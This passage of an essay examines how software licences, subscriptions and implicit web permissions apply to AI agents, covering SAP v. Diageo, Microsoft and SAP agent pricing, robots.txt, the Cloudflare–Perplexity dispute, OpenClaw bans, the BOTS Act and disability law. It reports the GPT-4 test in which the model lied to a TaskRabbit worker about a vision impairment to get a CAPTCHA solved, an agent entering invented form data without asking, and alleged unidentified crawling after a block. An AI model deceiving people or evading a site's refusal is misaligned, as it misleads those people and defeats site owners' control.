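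Diageo then introduced a system called Connect, which let its customers place orders online instead of telephoning a call centre. Connect ran on Salesforce's software but exchanged data with mySAP ERP. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP against Diageo in indirect licensing case*, SAP argued that the 5,800 customers had become users of its program and asked for £54,503,578 in licence fees. Mrs Justice O'Farrell agreed that this was indirect use that required payment, and left the amount for a later trial.

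The result is a problem for a company that wants an agent to do what Connect did. A customer who telephoned Diageo presumably needed no licence, because an employee entered the order. When software replaced the employee, SAP could count the customer as a user. Hunton & Williams' *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP* (2017) identifies the key factor as whether the connected systems could do their work without mySAP ERP. An agent that looks up stock levels in that program can't. But the employee at the call centre couldn't have answered without the program either, so the test seems to cover the customer who telephoned as well. The words "or indirectly" in Diageo's contract justify the decision better, and a licence without them might lead to a different one.

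Microsoft's product terms have a general rule against what the company calls multiplexing, which means putting something between people and a program so that fewer of them appear to use it. Any method, "for example, hardware, software, or automation", that reduces the number of people who directly or indirectly use a product "does not reduce the number of Licenses of any type that Customer needs". A company also can't avoid the rule by passing one licence between people, because Microsoft generally forbids moving a licence again within 90 days, except to cover for an absent colleague or a broken device.

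### How software companies charge for agents in 2026

Microsoft switched from counting agents to counting people in its licences for Agent 365, a product that lets a company supervise and secure the agents its staff use. In November 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that administrators would assign an "A365" licence when they approved an agent. SAMexpert's *Agent 365* quotes preview terms under which the licences were "for assignment to agent instances only". By July 27, 2026, the date of the copy in Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), Microsoft was licensing the human users instead.

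Under Microsoft's current rule for Agent 365, agents need no licence of their own, and one licensed person can run any number of them. Microsoft charges $15 per user a month, explaining that every agent is associated with a person who uses, owns or manages it. If an unlicensed colleague benefits from the paid features, the company may be in breach. Microsoft concedes that customers currently have "limited visibility" into who interacts with which agent, so a company could break this rule without knowing it. The Agent 365 licence covers supervision of agents, and the multiplexing rule still determines who needs a licence for the software an agent operates.

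SAP was more restrictive. On April 27, 2026, it published a policy on its APIs, the interfaces through which other programs reach its software. *SAP API Policy 2026* (2026) quotes the central clause, which prohibits "interaction or integration with (semi-)autonomous or generative AI systems" except through routes SAP has endorsed. SAP (2026) told customers in slides that they may use any outside AI platform that connects through such a route, and promised to talk to them before restricting anyone.

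The endorsed routes can cost money. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* describes one that charges for each call and compares it to an "agent tax". SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told investors that customers wouldn't have to pay to access their own data, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*. But the user group DSAG complained in its statement *New SAP API Policy* that customers still had questions about how to interpret the documents. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warned of a "pricing cliff" in 2027 that SAP hadn't yet discussed.

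Other companies limit how many requests agents can make. PYMNTS reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, caps requests through its connection for outside agents at 5,000 a day or 50,000 a month, though it may allow exceptions.

### Ten employees and one agent

Suppose ten employees each have a licence for their company's stock system. The company gives them one shared agent with its own login, and from then on they ask the agent for stock figures and never open the system themselves. The agent also enters orders for 200 outside customers. The number of licences the company needs depends on what the contract counts:

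| What the contract counts | Licences needed |
|---|---|
| Accounts that log in | 1 |
| Employees who use the system, directly or through the agent | 10 |
| Those employees, plus the agent as a user | 11 |
| Everyone who uses the system indirectly, including customers | 210 |
| Work done, such as calls or orders | No fixed number |

The company would like to pay for one licence, but Microsoft's multiplexing rule is meant to prevent that. The ten employees would still need ten licences. If the contract covers indirect use and the customers order through the agent themselves, SAP's argument against Diageo would count the customers too, bringing the total to 210. If the customers instead telephone an employee who then instructs the agent, the company has a good case for not counting them.

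Whether licences are counted per person or per agent also affects which arrangement is cheaper. At Agent 365's current per-person price, licences for the ten employees cost $150 a month whether they share one agent or have fifty. Under the per-agent preview terms, the company would have needed one licence if they shared an agent and fifty if they had fifty agents.

The vendor's real difficulty arises if the company later finds that two people and an agent can do the work of ten. The other eight leave or move to different jobs, and no longer use the stock system even indirectly. Under a per-person rule, the company then needs only two licences, and it has done nothing wrong. ERP Today's *SAP Shifts to AI Consumption Pricing as Agents Threaten SaaS Revenue Model* gives this as the reason SAP is moving towards charging for the work its software does.

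### One subscriber, one beneficiary

The newspaper subscriber can argue that she has paid and that nobody else benefits. This argument is strong when the licence limits only the purpose of the use, because *Great Minds* puts the burden of excluding helpers on the licensor. It is also strong against a per-person limit if the provider deletes the article once she has her answer. But she usually can't check whether it does, so her claim that nobody else benefits depends on a promise from a company that might profit by breaking it.

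The argument that a licence holder is the only beneficiary is weaker at work. An employer that replaces ten logins with one isn't really the only beneficiary, because ten people still get what they used to pay for separately.

Publishers and software companies answer that they set the price of each licence for one human reader or worker. This is convincing for per-seat licences, because the customer agreed to pay by the number of people. If one seat could serve a whole department through an agent, the vendor would have to charge more per seat, and small firms with only one user would pay more to make up for customers who share seats.

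The same answer is less convincing for a flat subscription. A newspaper charges the same to someone who reads every article and someone who reads none, so it has already accepted wide differences in use. An agent that opened the entire archive overnight would undermine a price based on how much a person can read, but one that summarised a single article would not. The argument is also weaker when the vendor exempts its own agent. SAP's policy permits its own assistant, Joule, as PYMNTS points out, and Joule can reduce the need for human users just as an outside agent can. SAP may have security reasons to trust Joule more, but it can't justify the different treatment by saying that its prices assumed human users.

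## Free tiers and unwritten permissions

A newspaper subscriber can read her licence to find out whether it allows a helper. But when she looks up train times on a railway's website, or reads the few free articles a month that another newspaper gives every visitor, her permission is implicit. People infer it from custom or from how the service works. If she sends an agent instead, no written clause settles whether the permission covers the agent.

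### What a door knocker permits

In a case about a police dog, the US Supreme Court described an implicit permission in unusual detail. In 2006, two Miami-Dade detectives took a drug-sniffing dog onto Joelis Jardines's front porch without a warrant. The dog sat at the door to signal that it smelled drugs, and the detectives used that signal to get a warrant to search the house. The Court had to decide whether Jardines had implicitly allowed them onto the porch to do this.

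Scalia (2013), in *Florida v. Jardines*, wrote for the majority that visitors to a home with a door knocker have customary permission to walk up the front path, knock and wait briefly, but must leave unless asked to stay. He noted that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters follow these terms without legal training. The permission doesn't cover searching a porch with a trained dog, so the detectives who did this had exceeded it. In a passage reproduced in Case Clips (2013), Scalia took the underlying rule from a 1922 opinion by Justice Holmes, who thought that a licence could arise from "the habits of the country".

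Alito (2013), writing for the four dissenters, thought the licence was broader and let any member of the public come to the door for a short time, including people who deliver mail or flyers and don't want to speak to anyone. The disagreement matters for agents. If the visitor's purpose limits the permission, a railway's website may be open to an agent that checks a train for a passenger but closed to one that copies the timetable for a competitor, even when both load the same page. If visitors only have to be brief and keep to the path, the railway has weaker grounds to object to either agent.

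Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* applies this reasoning to computers. Kerr infers permission from the kind of space, the means of entry and the context. Anyone may try the front door of a flower shop on a weekday afternoon, but doing the same at a private house would alarm the owner. People may not climb through an open window, which is there to let in light, or use a lost key they find in the street.

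Kerr compares a public website to a stall at a fair. In his view, an owner who sets up a server to answer every request has invited everyone, including bots, except where the owner requires proof of identity, such as a password. He regards terms of use, hard-to-guess web addresses and even blocks on particular IP addresses as "speed bumps" that do not withdraw the invitation, but a judge had already treated an IP block as a clear withdrawal of permission in *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013).

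On Kerr's view, an agent that looks up a train time on a public page has all the permission it needs. But he is asking who deserves to be arrested, and a lot of unwelcome behaviour isn't criminal. In a survey Kerr cites, Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults to rate, from one to six, how far people were authorized to use a computer as they did. An employee who checked the weather on an employer's computer received an average rating of only 2.32, yet 60 percent of respondents thought he should not be punished. A website's owner can also fairly object to visits that no court should punish.

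Custom is less helpful for deciding what agents may do than for deciding who may knock on a door, because habits around agents have had so little time to form. Kerr already thought in 2016 that the norms of the web were too unsettled for judges to look up, and that courts should choose the best rule and let custom develop around it. On that approach, the reasons for a permission matter a good deal.

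### The argument from scale

A householder with a door knocker has never had to say how often people may knock. If a machine knocked at every house in town once a minute, waited briefly and left, it would be following Scalia's terms to the letter, and nobody would think the knocker had invited it. The general argument can be put like this:

1. Some permissions are generous because people are slow and few.
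2. Agents can be fast and numerous.
3. An implicit permission covers only what the person who gave it could reasonably be taken to have accepted.
4. So these permissions don't extend to agents unchanged.

The third premise is easier to accept for unwritten permissions than for written ones. A customer with a contract can argue that the seller should have written a limit into it, but someone who relies on a custom has to accept the reasons behind it too. The first premise is true only of some permissions. A store's willingness to sell ink doesn't depend on its customers being slow, since it would gladly sell them more. But a volunteer who answers strangers' tax questions for free relies on few people taking the trouble to write.

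The word "unchanged" also matters, because the conclusion still allows agents as long as something else limits use the way human slowness used to. In many cases, a cap on the number of requests would be enough.

An agent could work at human pace, spending as long on each page as its user would, doing one thing at a time and stopping when she goes to bed. The second premise is false of such an agent, so the argument gives a website no reason to exclude it. Pattison and colleagues rely on a similar distinction. They observe that most earlier bots did things no person could have done alone, whereas an agent's operator can limit it to tasks its user could have done herself. A person who loads a thousand pages with a simple script causes the same trouble as a fast agent, which suggests that the trouble comes from the number of pages.

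Even agents that work at human pace can cause problems. A restaurant gets a manageable number of enquiries about tables partly because ringing round is tedious. If each diner's agent checks forty restaurants before booking one, the restaurants together handle forty enquiries for one dinner. The diners could have made those enquiries themselves, but wouldn't have bothered. A cap on how fast each visitor may ask questions wouldn't restore the limit that effort used to impose, but a small deposit for holding a table might.

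### Public records and "practical obscurity"

American law has accepted at least once that a large enough quantity of public information can call for a different rule. In the Supreme Court case *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a CBS correspondent and a press organization had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had been described by a state commission as dominated by organized crime. The journalists wanted only the parts that were already public record, and they argued that Medico had almost no privacy left in them.

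The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerized summary in one place. The government called the protection that comes from records being scattered "practical obscurity". The Court also reasoned that the government would not have needed to spend money compiling the files if the information had been freely available.

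When courts put their records online, an agent can search them thoroughly in an afternoon, as readily for a nosy neighbour as for a reporter. Any member of the public may make each of these lookups, but the clerk who allows them may have assumed that nobody would look up every case.

The decision is more useful for its reasoning than as a precedent. The Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to decide whether the government had to release a file the FBI had already compiled. It didn't hold that a citizen who visited every courthouse in the country would be doing anything wrong. It protected Medico's interest, not the courthouses', so it supports limits on assembling a profile of a person much better than it supports a website owner's complaint that agents are a nuisance. The decision gives no reason to stop a tenant's agent from checking whether one landlord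 has been sued.

### What robots.txt covers

The closest thing to a settled custom on the open web is still robots.txt, a file in which a site owner lists pages that programs should avoid. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, and he and three Google employees wrote it up as a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. They wrote the standard for "crawlers", automatic programs that go through websites, and specified that its rules are not a form of access authorization. Ignoring the file is discourteous, but it doesn't bypass a technical barrier.

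It is doubtful that robots.txt applies to a page an agent opens at its user's request. A crawler chooses its own pages and may take the whole site, whereas a browser opens the page its user wants, and nobody expects Firefox to check robots.txt first. An agent that opens one named article is much like a browser. An agent told to find everything a site has published about heat pumps is closer to a crawler, though it works for one person and only for a short time.

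AI companies have answered the question differently. In 2025 Google told site owners in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignored robots.txt, while Anthropic said they could use the file to block the program that opened pages for Claude's users. Neither practice was common enough to count as the custom.

The robots.txt file is still good evidence of what a site's owner wants, though its strength depends on what the owner wrote. An owner who asked all robots to keep out in 2015 was probably thinking of search engines and had no view about AI assistants acting for readers. But if the file names the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, the owner has considered such assistants and refused them access. That refusal may not be legally binding, but it rules out any claim that the owner's silence implied permission.

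In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of visiting websites with programs that didn't identify themselves. Cloudflare reported that customers had asked Perplexity's programs to stay away through robots.txt and had also blocked them, but found Perplexity using their pages anyway. Cloudflare then set up new websites that no search engine listed, asked all bots to keep out, and questioned Perplexity about the contents. Perplexity's answers included details from the pages. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

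Perplexity replied that it fetched such pages only when a user asked a question and didn't store them for training. It also said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, which rents out remote browsers to many customers.

The first part of this reply is fairly strong. Cloudflare's engineers had asked about those websites, so the test doesn't show that Perplexity would have visited them otherwise. But a user's request doesn't explain why Perplexity would visit a site without identifying itself after the site had blocked it by name. If Cloudflare identified the traffic correctly, that is the more serious complaint, because a site that has blocked a visitor by name hasn't agreed to let it in unidentified, even at a user's request.

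### How much traffic agents cause

About 80 percent of the AI crawling that Cloudflare saw in the year to mid-2025 was for training models, 18 percent was for search, and only about 2 percent came from users' requests. Pattison and colleagues also attribute most of the load to training-data scrapers, which their proposed right of access wouldn't protect. Complaints about AI traffic often group agents with these scrapers, but a website that blocked its readers' agents in 2025 to save on server costs was addressing a very small part of the problem.

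That share is probably out of date. Cloudflare reported at the end of 2025 that user-requested crawling had grown more than fifteenfold during the year. The count also misses agents that run in their users' own browsers, because they look like people. We can therefore tell from the figures that agents were a minor source of automated traffic in 2025, but not how much they cause now.

Even a small share can be a lot of requests. During the dispute, Cloudflare said that Perplexity's declared user fetcher made 20 to 25 million requests a day across the sites Cloudflare serves, and attributed another 3 to 6 million to undeclared visitors. Perplexity said that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. The companies were counting different things, and each had a reason to prefer its own number. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that each query generates twenty times a human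 visitor's traffic, but that estimate is anecdotal and weaker evidence than the companies' counts. A site owner who wants to justify a limit would find better evidence in the site's own logs.

### Free articles

According to Kerr, the *New York Times* used to let visitors read ten free stories a month and counted them with a cookie in the reader's browser. A reader who cleared her cookies could start again. Kerr doesn't think this was a trespass, because browsers let people manage their cookies and the newspaper hadn't locked the articles. Clearing cookies was just enough of a hassle that some regular readers subscribed instead.

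Resetting a newspaper's count of free articles is no hassle for an agent. If it opens a clean remote browser for every task, it may start each visit with a count of zero, even though neither its user nor its provider intends to get around the limit. The newspaper counts browsers because that is easy, but it is offering ten articles to each reader. The natural reading is that she still has ten in total, whether she or her agent opens them. A newspaper that wants to enforce that limit can require a free sign-in, which is the kind of gate Kerr thinks the law should respect. But it would lose some casual readers, who are one reason for offering free articles.

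### A flat price and an agent that never stops

A flat monthly price is based on a guess about how much the average customer will use. AI companies sell their own models this way, and agents have made usage much harder to guess.

Suppose a plan costs $100 a month and has no cap on use. Each request sends the model 10,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and gets 1,000 back. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, at a metered price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. At those prices, each request would cost 4.5 cents. Assume a person makes five requests an hour, eight hours a day, 22 days a month.

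| Who uses the plan | Requests a month | Value at metered prices |
|---|---|---|
| A person during working hours | 880 | $39.60 |
| An agent at the same hourly pace, day and night for 30 days | 3,600 | $162 |
| An agent making one request a minute, day and night for 30 days | 43,200 | $1,944 |

The agent in the second row never works faster than a person, but it uses more than the plan costs because it doesn't sleep. The argument from scale applies even to an agent that works at human speed, unless it also works roughly human hours.

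The third row shows that a few such customers are enough to push the value of requests above subscription revenue. A hundred average subscribers pay $10,000 between them and use $3,960 worth of requests. If four of them switch to agents that run all day at one request a minute, usage rises to about $11,578. The company then has to raise the price for the other 96, limit everyone, or do something about the four. These usage figures are based on the metered prices the company charges, not its own costs, so it might not be losing money at exactly that point, but the pattern would be the same at a lower cost per request.

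The example's assumptions are fairly close to at least one real case. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who describes himself as a demanding user found that his assistant would cost $25 to $50 a day once Anthropic metered it. The busiest agent in the example would cost $64.80. The Next Web puts a day of autonomous use at $1,000 to $5,000 but gives no source, so the analyst's own bill is better evidence of what a heavy individual user might consume.

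Real plans usually have caps, and a subscriber can argue that she may use anything below the cap as she likes. The company can answer that it set the cap expecting most people to rarely reach it, just as a gym sells more memberships than it could serve at once. Both are right about what they assumed. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page now states that the advertised limits of its individual plans "assume ordinary, individual usage". That is better than leaving customers to guess, though a subscriber whose agent tidies her inbox every night could fairly consider her usage ordinary.

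### OpenClaw on a personal subscription

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, needs a language model to drive it. In early 2026, many users connected it to one by signing in with a personal subscription to Claude or to one of Google's AI plans. In these cases the AI company was the platform, and the agent was using an allowance that its user had paid for.

Google acted first, suspending numerous OpenClaw users from Antigravity, its AI coding platform, in February, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026). Google's Varun Mohan wrote of a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had badly degraded the service for others, as quoted in Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third-party tools*. "Malicious" was a harsh word for paying customers, some of whom were on the expensive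 Ultra plan and may not have known they were breaking a rule. Google evidently reconsidered the penalty, as a notice in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on its developer forum, announced an automatic unban for everyone affected.

Google still prohibits users from connecting third-party software through the login for Gemini CLI, a coding tool. The tool's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* page names OpenClaw as an example, so anyone who has read it can no longer claim implicit permission.

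Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions on April 4. In an email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company wrote that such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, who heads its coding tool Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Customers could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid for what they used, and Anthropic gave each a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

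This is the argument from scale almost word for word, and it is a believable account of the costs, but it fits the rule less well. Anthropic had restricted a kind of software, so a subscriber who used OpenClaw for ten minutes a day lost her access while another could use Claude Code heavily all day. Anthropic's own tool had caused the same trouble before. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that in 2025 the company restricted Claude Code because some people were running it around the clock. That restriction limited how much those customers could use.

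OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. He had joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI in February, so both sides had an interest in the dispute. A company could have an honest reason to favour its own tools, for instance if they do the same work with fewer tokens, but that would also be a reason to charge by the token.

Anthropic moved in that direction in May. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) describes a new monthly credit that subscribers could spend on outside agents at metered prices. The credit was to be $20 on the Pro plan and $100 on the cheaper Max plan, according to *Anthropic reverses third-party agent ban, introduces Agent SDK credit tier*. Chatting in a browser and typing into Claude Code would still count against the ordinary allowance.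 Under this arrangement, the light user of OpenClaw would have kept her agent at no extra cost, and the heavy user would have paid for usage beyond the credit.

Anthropic paused the change on June 15, and the credit never took effect in that form. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that third-party apps still drew on subscribers' plan limits "for now". Yet Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, a blog post from July, reproduces a warning he saw when he connected another outside tool, Pi, to his subscription. The warning said that third-party use was billed by the token and didn't come out of his plan, and he reports that Anthropic charged him that way. In October the company added monthly credits for metered use to its Max, Ultra and Team plans and repeated that nothing else had changed. Subscribers in 2026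 had reason to be confused about what their allowance covered.

Anthropic has clearer rules for developers, who may not offer a Claude login in their own products or send requests through their customers' personal plans. A customer may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code wherever it runs. These rules limit who may handle the customer's credentials, not how much she uses Claude.

By October Anthropic was also selling an agent that works while its user is away. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet's Background Checks Draw on Subscribers' Plan Limits* (2026) reports that Duet checks a subscriber's connected accounts every few hours and that each check uses part of the subscriber's normal allowance. So Anthropic can hardly argue that a personal plan is only for a person at a keyboard. But Duet also shows that a flat-rate plan can accommodate an agent if its work counts against the same limit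 as the user's own.

### Machine accounts

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, put its permission for automated accounts in writing long before AI agents could use the site well. Under its terms of service, only a human may create an account, but a person may set up a "machine account" that only performs automated tasks. That person accepts the terms for it, gives a valid email address and is responsible for whatever it does, even if several people direct it. Each user may have one free personal account and one free machine account.

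The rule settles most of the questions that an implicit permission leaves open. Other programmers can see that a machine did the work, GitHub knows who is responsible, and nobody can multiply a free allowance by creating extra accounts. It suits an agent that has a job of its own, such as testing every change to a program. It doesn't help much with an agent that acts inside its user's personal account, where its work appears under the user's name. Software companies that charge by the named user could adopt something similar, but a free service has a greater need to limit the number of accounts because it can't charge for extra ones to recover their cost.

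### One for each person

Some allowances are explicitly for one person, such as four tickets per buyer or one free trial per customer. Sending more agents doesn't enlarge the allowance, and neither does having an agent sign up again with a new email address. Companies have often tolerated a few people opening extra accounts by hand, because it is tiresome and most give up, but they would be foolish to tolerate it from software that can do it all day.

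Kerr is more careful about people whose accounts a company has closed. He thinks whether they may open new ones depends on what the closure would reasonably convey to them. A new account used properly is fine if the message was "don't do that", but not if it was "go away and never come back". An agent that finds its user's account suspended often can't tell which the company meant, so it should ask the user before registering again.

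In *United States v. Lowson* (2010), prosecutors charged people who had used software to buy tickets in bulk from Ticketmaster despite its CAPTCHAs. Kerr calls it a close case but concludes that getting past a CAPTCHA isn't a computer trespass, because the site shows the answer to every visitor and a person is responsible for the request whether or not software sends it. In 2016, Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which set a narrower rule for ticket sales that doesn't depend on the meaning of trespass.

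The BOTS Act forbids bypassing a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also forbids anyone who took part in the bypassing, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets. The Act covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce it.

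The Act does not prohibit buying tickets with software, so an agent that waits in the online queue and buys two seats when the limit is four does not violate it. If the agent gets past a control that the seller uses to enforce the limit, its user may have a legal problem even though she wanted only two seats, because the Act is directed at circumvention, not the number of tickets. She does have a good argument that Congress was thinking of brokers who buy hundreds.

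## Accessibility exceptions and assistive use

A blind concert-goer may need an agent to get past a CAPTCHA that a sighted buyer solves in seconds. People often cite accessibility to suggest that the rules for agents should make exceptions for someone like her, but the word covers several things. Copyright law has exceptions for converting books into forms that disabled people can read. Some disabled people use agents as assistive technology, much as they use screen readers, which speak what is on a screen or send it to a braille display. Phones also have accessibility interfaces, which let assistive apps read the screen and press buttons, and general-purpose agents have started to use them. The right to turn a novel into braille doesn't include a right to send an agent through a shop's checkout, and an agent that uses an accessibility interface may have no disabled users.

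### Converting a text for one reader

The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 requires its member countries to allow accessible copies of books and other texts for people who are blind, have another disability that affects reading, or can't hold a book. One way to do this, under Article 4(2)(b), is to let the disabled reader, or "someone acting on his or her behalf", make an accessible copy for the reader's personal use if the reader has lawful access to the work. The treaty gives a carer as an example of someone who may act for the reader.

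Suppose a blind woman subscribes to a newspaper whose pages confuse her screen reader, and her agent turns an article into clean text with descriptions of the charts. If the agent is only a tool, she has made the copy herself, which the treaty allows. If the provider made it, the provider must count as someone acting on her behalf. A company can do that, and Article 4(2)(b) doesn't require helpers to work for free. But Article 4(2)(a), a separate rule for organizations that serve disabled readers, requires them to do so on a non-profit basis. A publisher could argue that a commercial provider is avoiding that condition by presenting itself as a carer. The argument is strong against a provider that builds a library of converted articles, but much weaker against one that converts a single article at a subscriber's request.

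A summary is harder to justify under the treaty than a conversion to an accessible format, because an accessible copy must respect the integrity of the original, apart from the changes that accessibility requires. Cutting 3,000 words to 200 saves time for any reader, so the agent needs another legal basis for the summary unless the user's disability calls for a simpler text.

The Marrakesh Treaty binds governments, so readers rely on their own country's law. The EU's 2017 directive protects both a disabled reader and a person acting on her behalf, and a contract can't override the exception. A newspaper's clause against AI tools therefore couldn't stop an eligible subscriber in the EU from having an article converted to an accessible format, though it might still stop her from having it summarized.

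The United States joined the Marrakesh Treaty in 2019, but section 121 of its Copyright Act protects only an "authorized entity", meaning a non-profit organization or government agency with a primary mission of providing specialized services to disabled people, such as help with reading. A company that sells agent subscriptions doesn't qualify, and neither does the reader. Both have to rely on fair use, and they have a good case. The House committee report on the 1976 Copyright Act gave the example of an individual who makes a single copy for a blind person as a free service. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit held that a group of university libraries could give print-disabled readers full digital copies of books. A provider that charges for its agent is further from the committee's example, though it still makes one copy for one reader.

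The US ban on breaking copyright owners' digital locks has exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years. The current exemption lets an eligible disabled person break a lock on an e-book that blocks reading aloud or interferes with assistive technology, if the publisher gets the market price. Authorized entities may do so too. The exemption doesn't mention a company acting for the reader, and the Librarian has no power to waive the separate ban on offering lock-breaking tools or services. A provider that advertised a lock-breaking feature would take a serious risk even if all its customers were blind. An agent that only reads pages its user has logged in to see doesn't have this problem.

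### An agent where a screen reader fails

These exceptions don't help with the ink order, because the shopper isn't trying to copy a text. Suppose she is blind and the store's programmers forgot to label the button for choosing a delivery address, so her screen reader announces only "button". An agent that works from an image of the page can recognize the button and press it. Without the agent, she might have to ask a sighted neighbour for help, who would then see her address and her bank card.

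Agents don't yet operate desktop applications reliably for blind users. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The researchers first had to build an accessible control panel, because existing agents are designed for users who can watch the screen. Participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, and GPT-5 completed 52.5 percent of them and partly completed another third. In one case the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins, which is a worse mistake for someone who can't glance at the menu. Some participants didn't let the agent handle banking or passwords, so the results don't cover the tasks they trusted it with least.

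GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but a more capable agent can still make decisions without its user's knowledge. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched a low-vision engineer try Perplexity's Comet by voice. He liked how fluid the conversation was and was optimistic about the technology. But Comet also entered invented data in a form on a government website without asking him, and chose a product option for him without mentioning that there was a choice. This was one session with one expert, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen. *Morae* (2025), which included a week-long field study with four blind or low-vision people, had already addressed the problem of hidden choices by proposing an agent that pauses when its user has a choice to make.

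*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an agent under conditions closer to those in which many disabled people work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.33 percent of everyday computer tasks in its normal mode, 41.67 percent when limited to the keyboard, and 28.33 percent when the view was magnified to 150 percent. An agent that shares a magnified screen with its user may therefore be much less useful than one with its own view of the page.

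### Does disability law override a ban?

If a store bans all agents, the blind shopper can argue that it must make an exception for her. She is entitled to shop there, she can't finish the order without an agent, and admitting the agent would be a small burden on the store. The store's simplest reply is that it could fix the button instead.

US law gives her some help against that reply. Under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, businesses open to the public must make reasonable changes to their policies when disabled customers need them for full and equal enjoyment of the service, unless the change would fundamentally alter the service. Businesses must also communicate effectively with disabled customers, but they can generally choose how. A store could offer to take her order by telephone, which might be adequate for ink, but not if the line is closed when the sale ends.

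*Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012) suggests that a disabled person needn't accept just any alternative a business offers. Tina Baughman, who had trouble walking and standing up, wanted to use a Segway at Disneyland, but Disney banned them and told her to use a wheelchair or scooter. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that she didn't need a Segway because she could manage without one. Disney had to consider how to give disabled guests an experience like everyone else's, though it could still exclude Segways if it proved that they weren't safe in its parks.

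Like an AI agent, the Segway in *Baughman* is an ordinary product that some disabled people need. If a checkout takes a sighted customer one minute and a screen-reader user fifteen, the case supports an argument that it isn't enough for the screen-reader user to be able to finish. The store could respond with evidence about safety, such as Comet's invented form entries. Federal rules require such objections to rest on actual risks, not speculation. The store would have a stronger case if agents endangered other customers than if they might get the shopper the wrong cartridge.

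The larger obstacle is that courts disagree about whether the Act covers businesses without premises. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied it to a website and app that customers used to order from physical restaurants. But in *Earll v. eBay* (2015), it ruled against a deaf woman who couldn't register as a seller because eBay verified identities by telephone. The court reasoned that eBay's services had no connection to a physical place the public could visit. A federal court in Massachusetts took the opposite view in a 2012 case about Netflix, so the shopper's rights may depend on where she sues.

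In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has applied to online shops and consumer banking since June 28, 2025, with an exemption for very small service businesses. Shops must make their websites accessible to disabled customers, including the identification, security and payment functions. The Act defines assistive technology by what people use it for, so an agent could qualify. But the Act mainly requires the website itself to be accessible, so a shop whose checkout works with screen readers has a good argument that it has complied, even if it blocks agents. Disabled customers in the EU therefore have a firmer right to an accessible checkout than to use an agent of their choice.

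No court decision, public complaint or official guidance in the United States or the EU appears to address a ban on agents under these laws. Lawyers in the Amazon case mentioned disabled users only in passing. McSherry and colleagues warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would let websites forbid screen readers, and Wu lists accessibility tools among the software that should inherit its user's access rights. These are good reasons not to treat assistive software as hacking. But a screen reader leaves every decision to the user, while an agent may choose the cartridge, so a store's reasons for restricting an agent might not justify blocking a screen reader.

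### Proving that a visitor is human

Visual CAPTCHAs block blind people as well as bots, because their designers assumed that people could see. The usual remedy is an alternative test, such as typing words from a recording. An audio test still excludes people who are both deaf and blind, and it gives bots a second way in. In 2017, researchers at the University of Maryland used ordinary speech-recognition services to pass Google's audio test about 85 percent of the time.

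The current web accessibility guidelines, WCAG 2.2, discourage sites from making people solve puzzles to log in unless another method or some help is available. Under these guidelines, a password manager counts as help with remembering a password. Counting an agent as help with a puzzle would be a small step, but the puzzle would then no longer keep agents out. Amazon's 2025 rule against agents solving CAPTCHAs made no exception for disabled customers.

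A ticket seller may use a CAPTCHA to check that a real person wants the seats, but the CAPTCHA only tests whether someone is operating the browser by hand. A blind concert-goer who has an AI agent buy her tickets fails that test, even though she is a real person who wants the seats. Requiring proof that each order is made on behalf of one real person would serve the seller's purpose without excluding her.

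A visitor's word would not be enough to establish a disability, because an agent can just as easily claim one on behalf of a sighted user. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

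### Android's accessibility service

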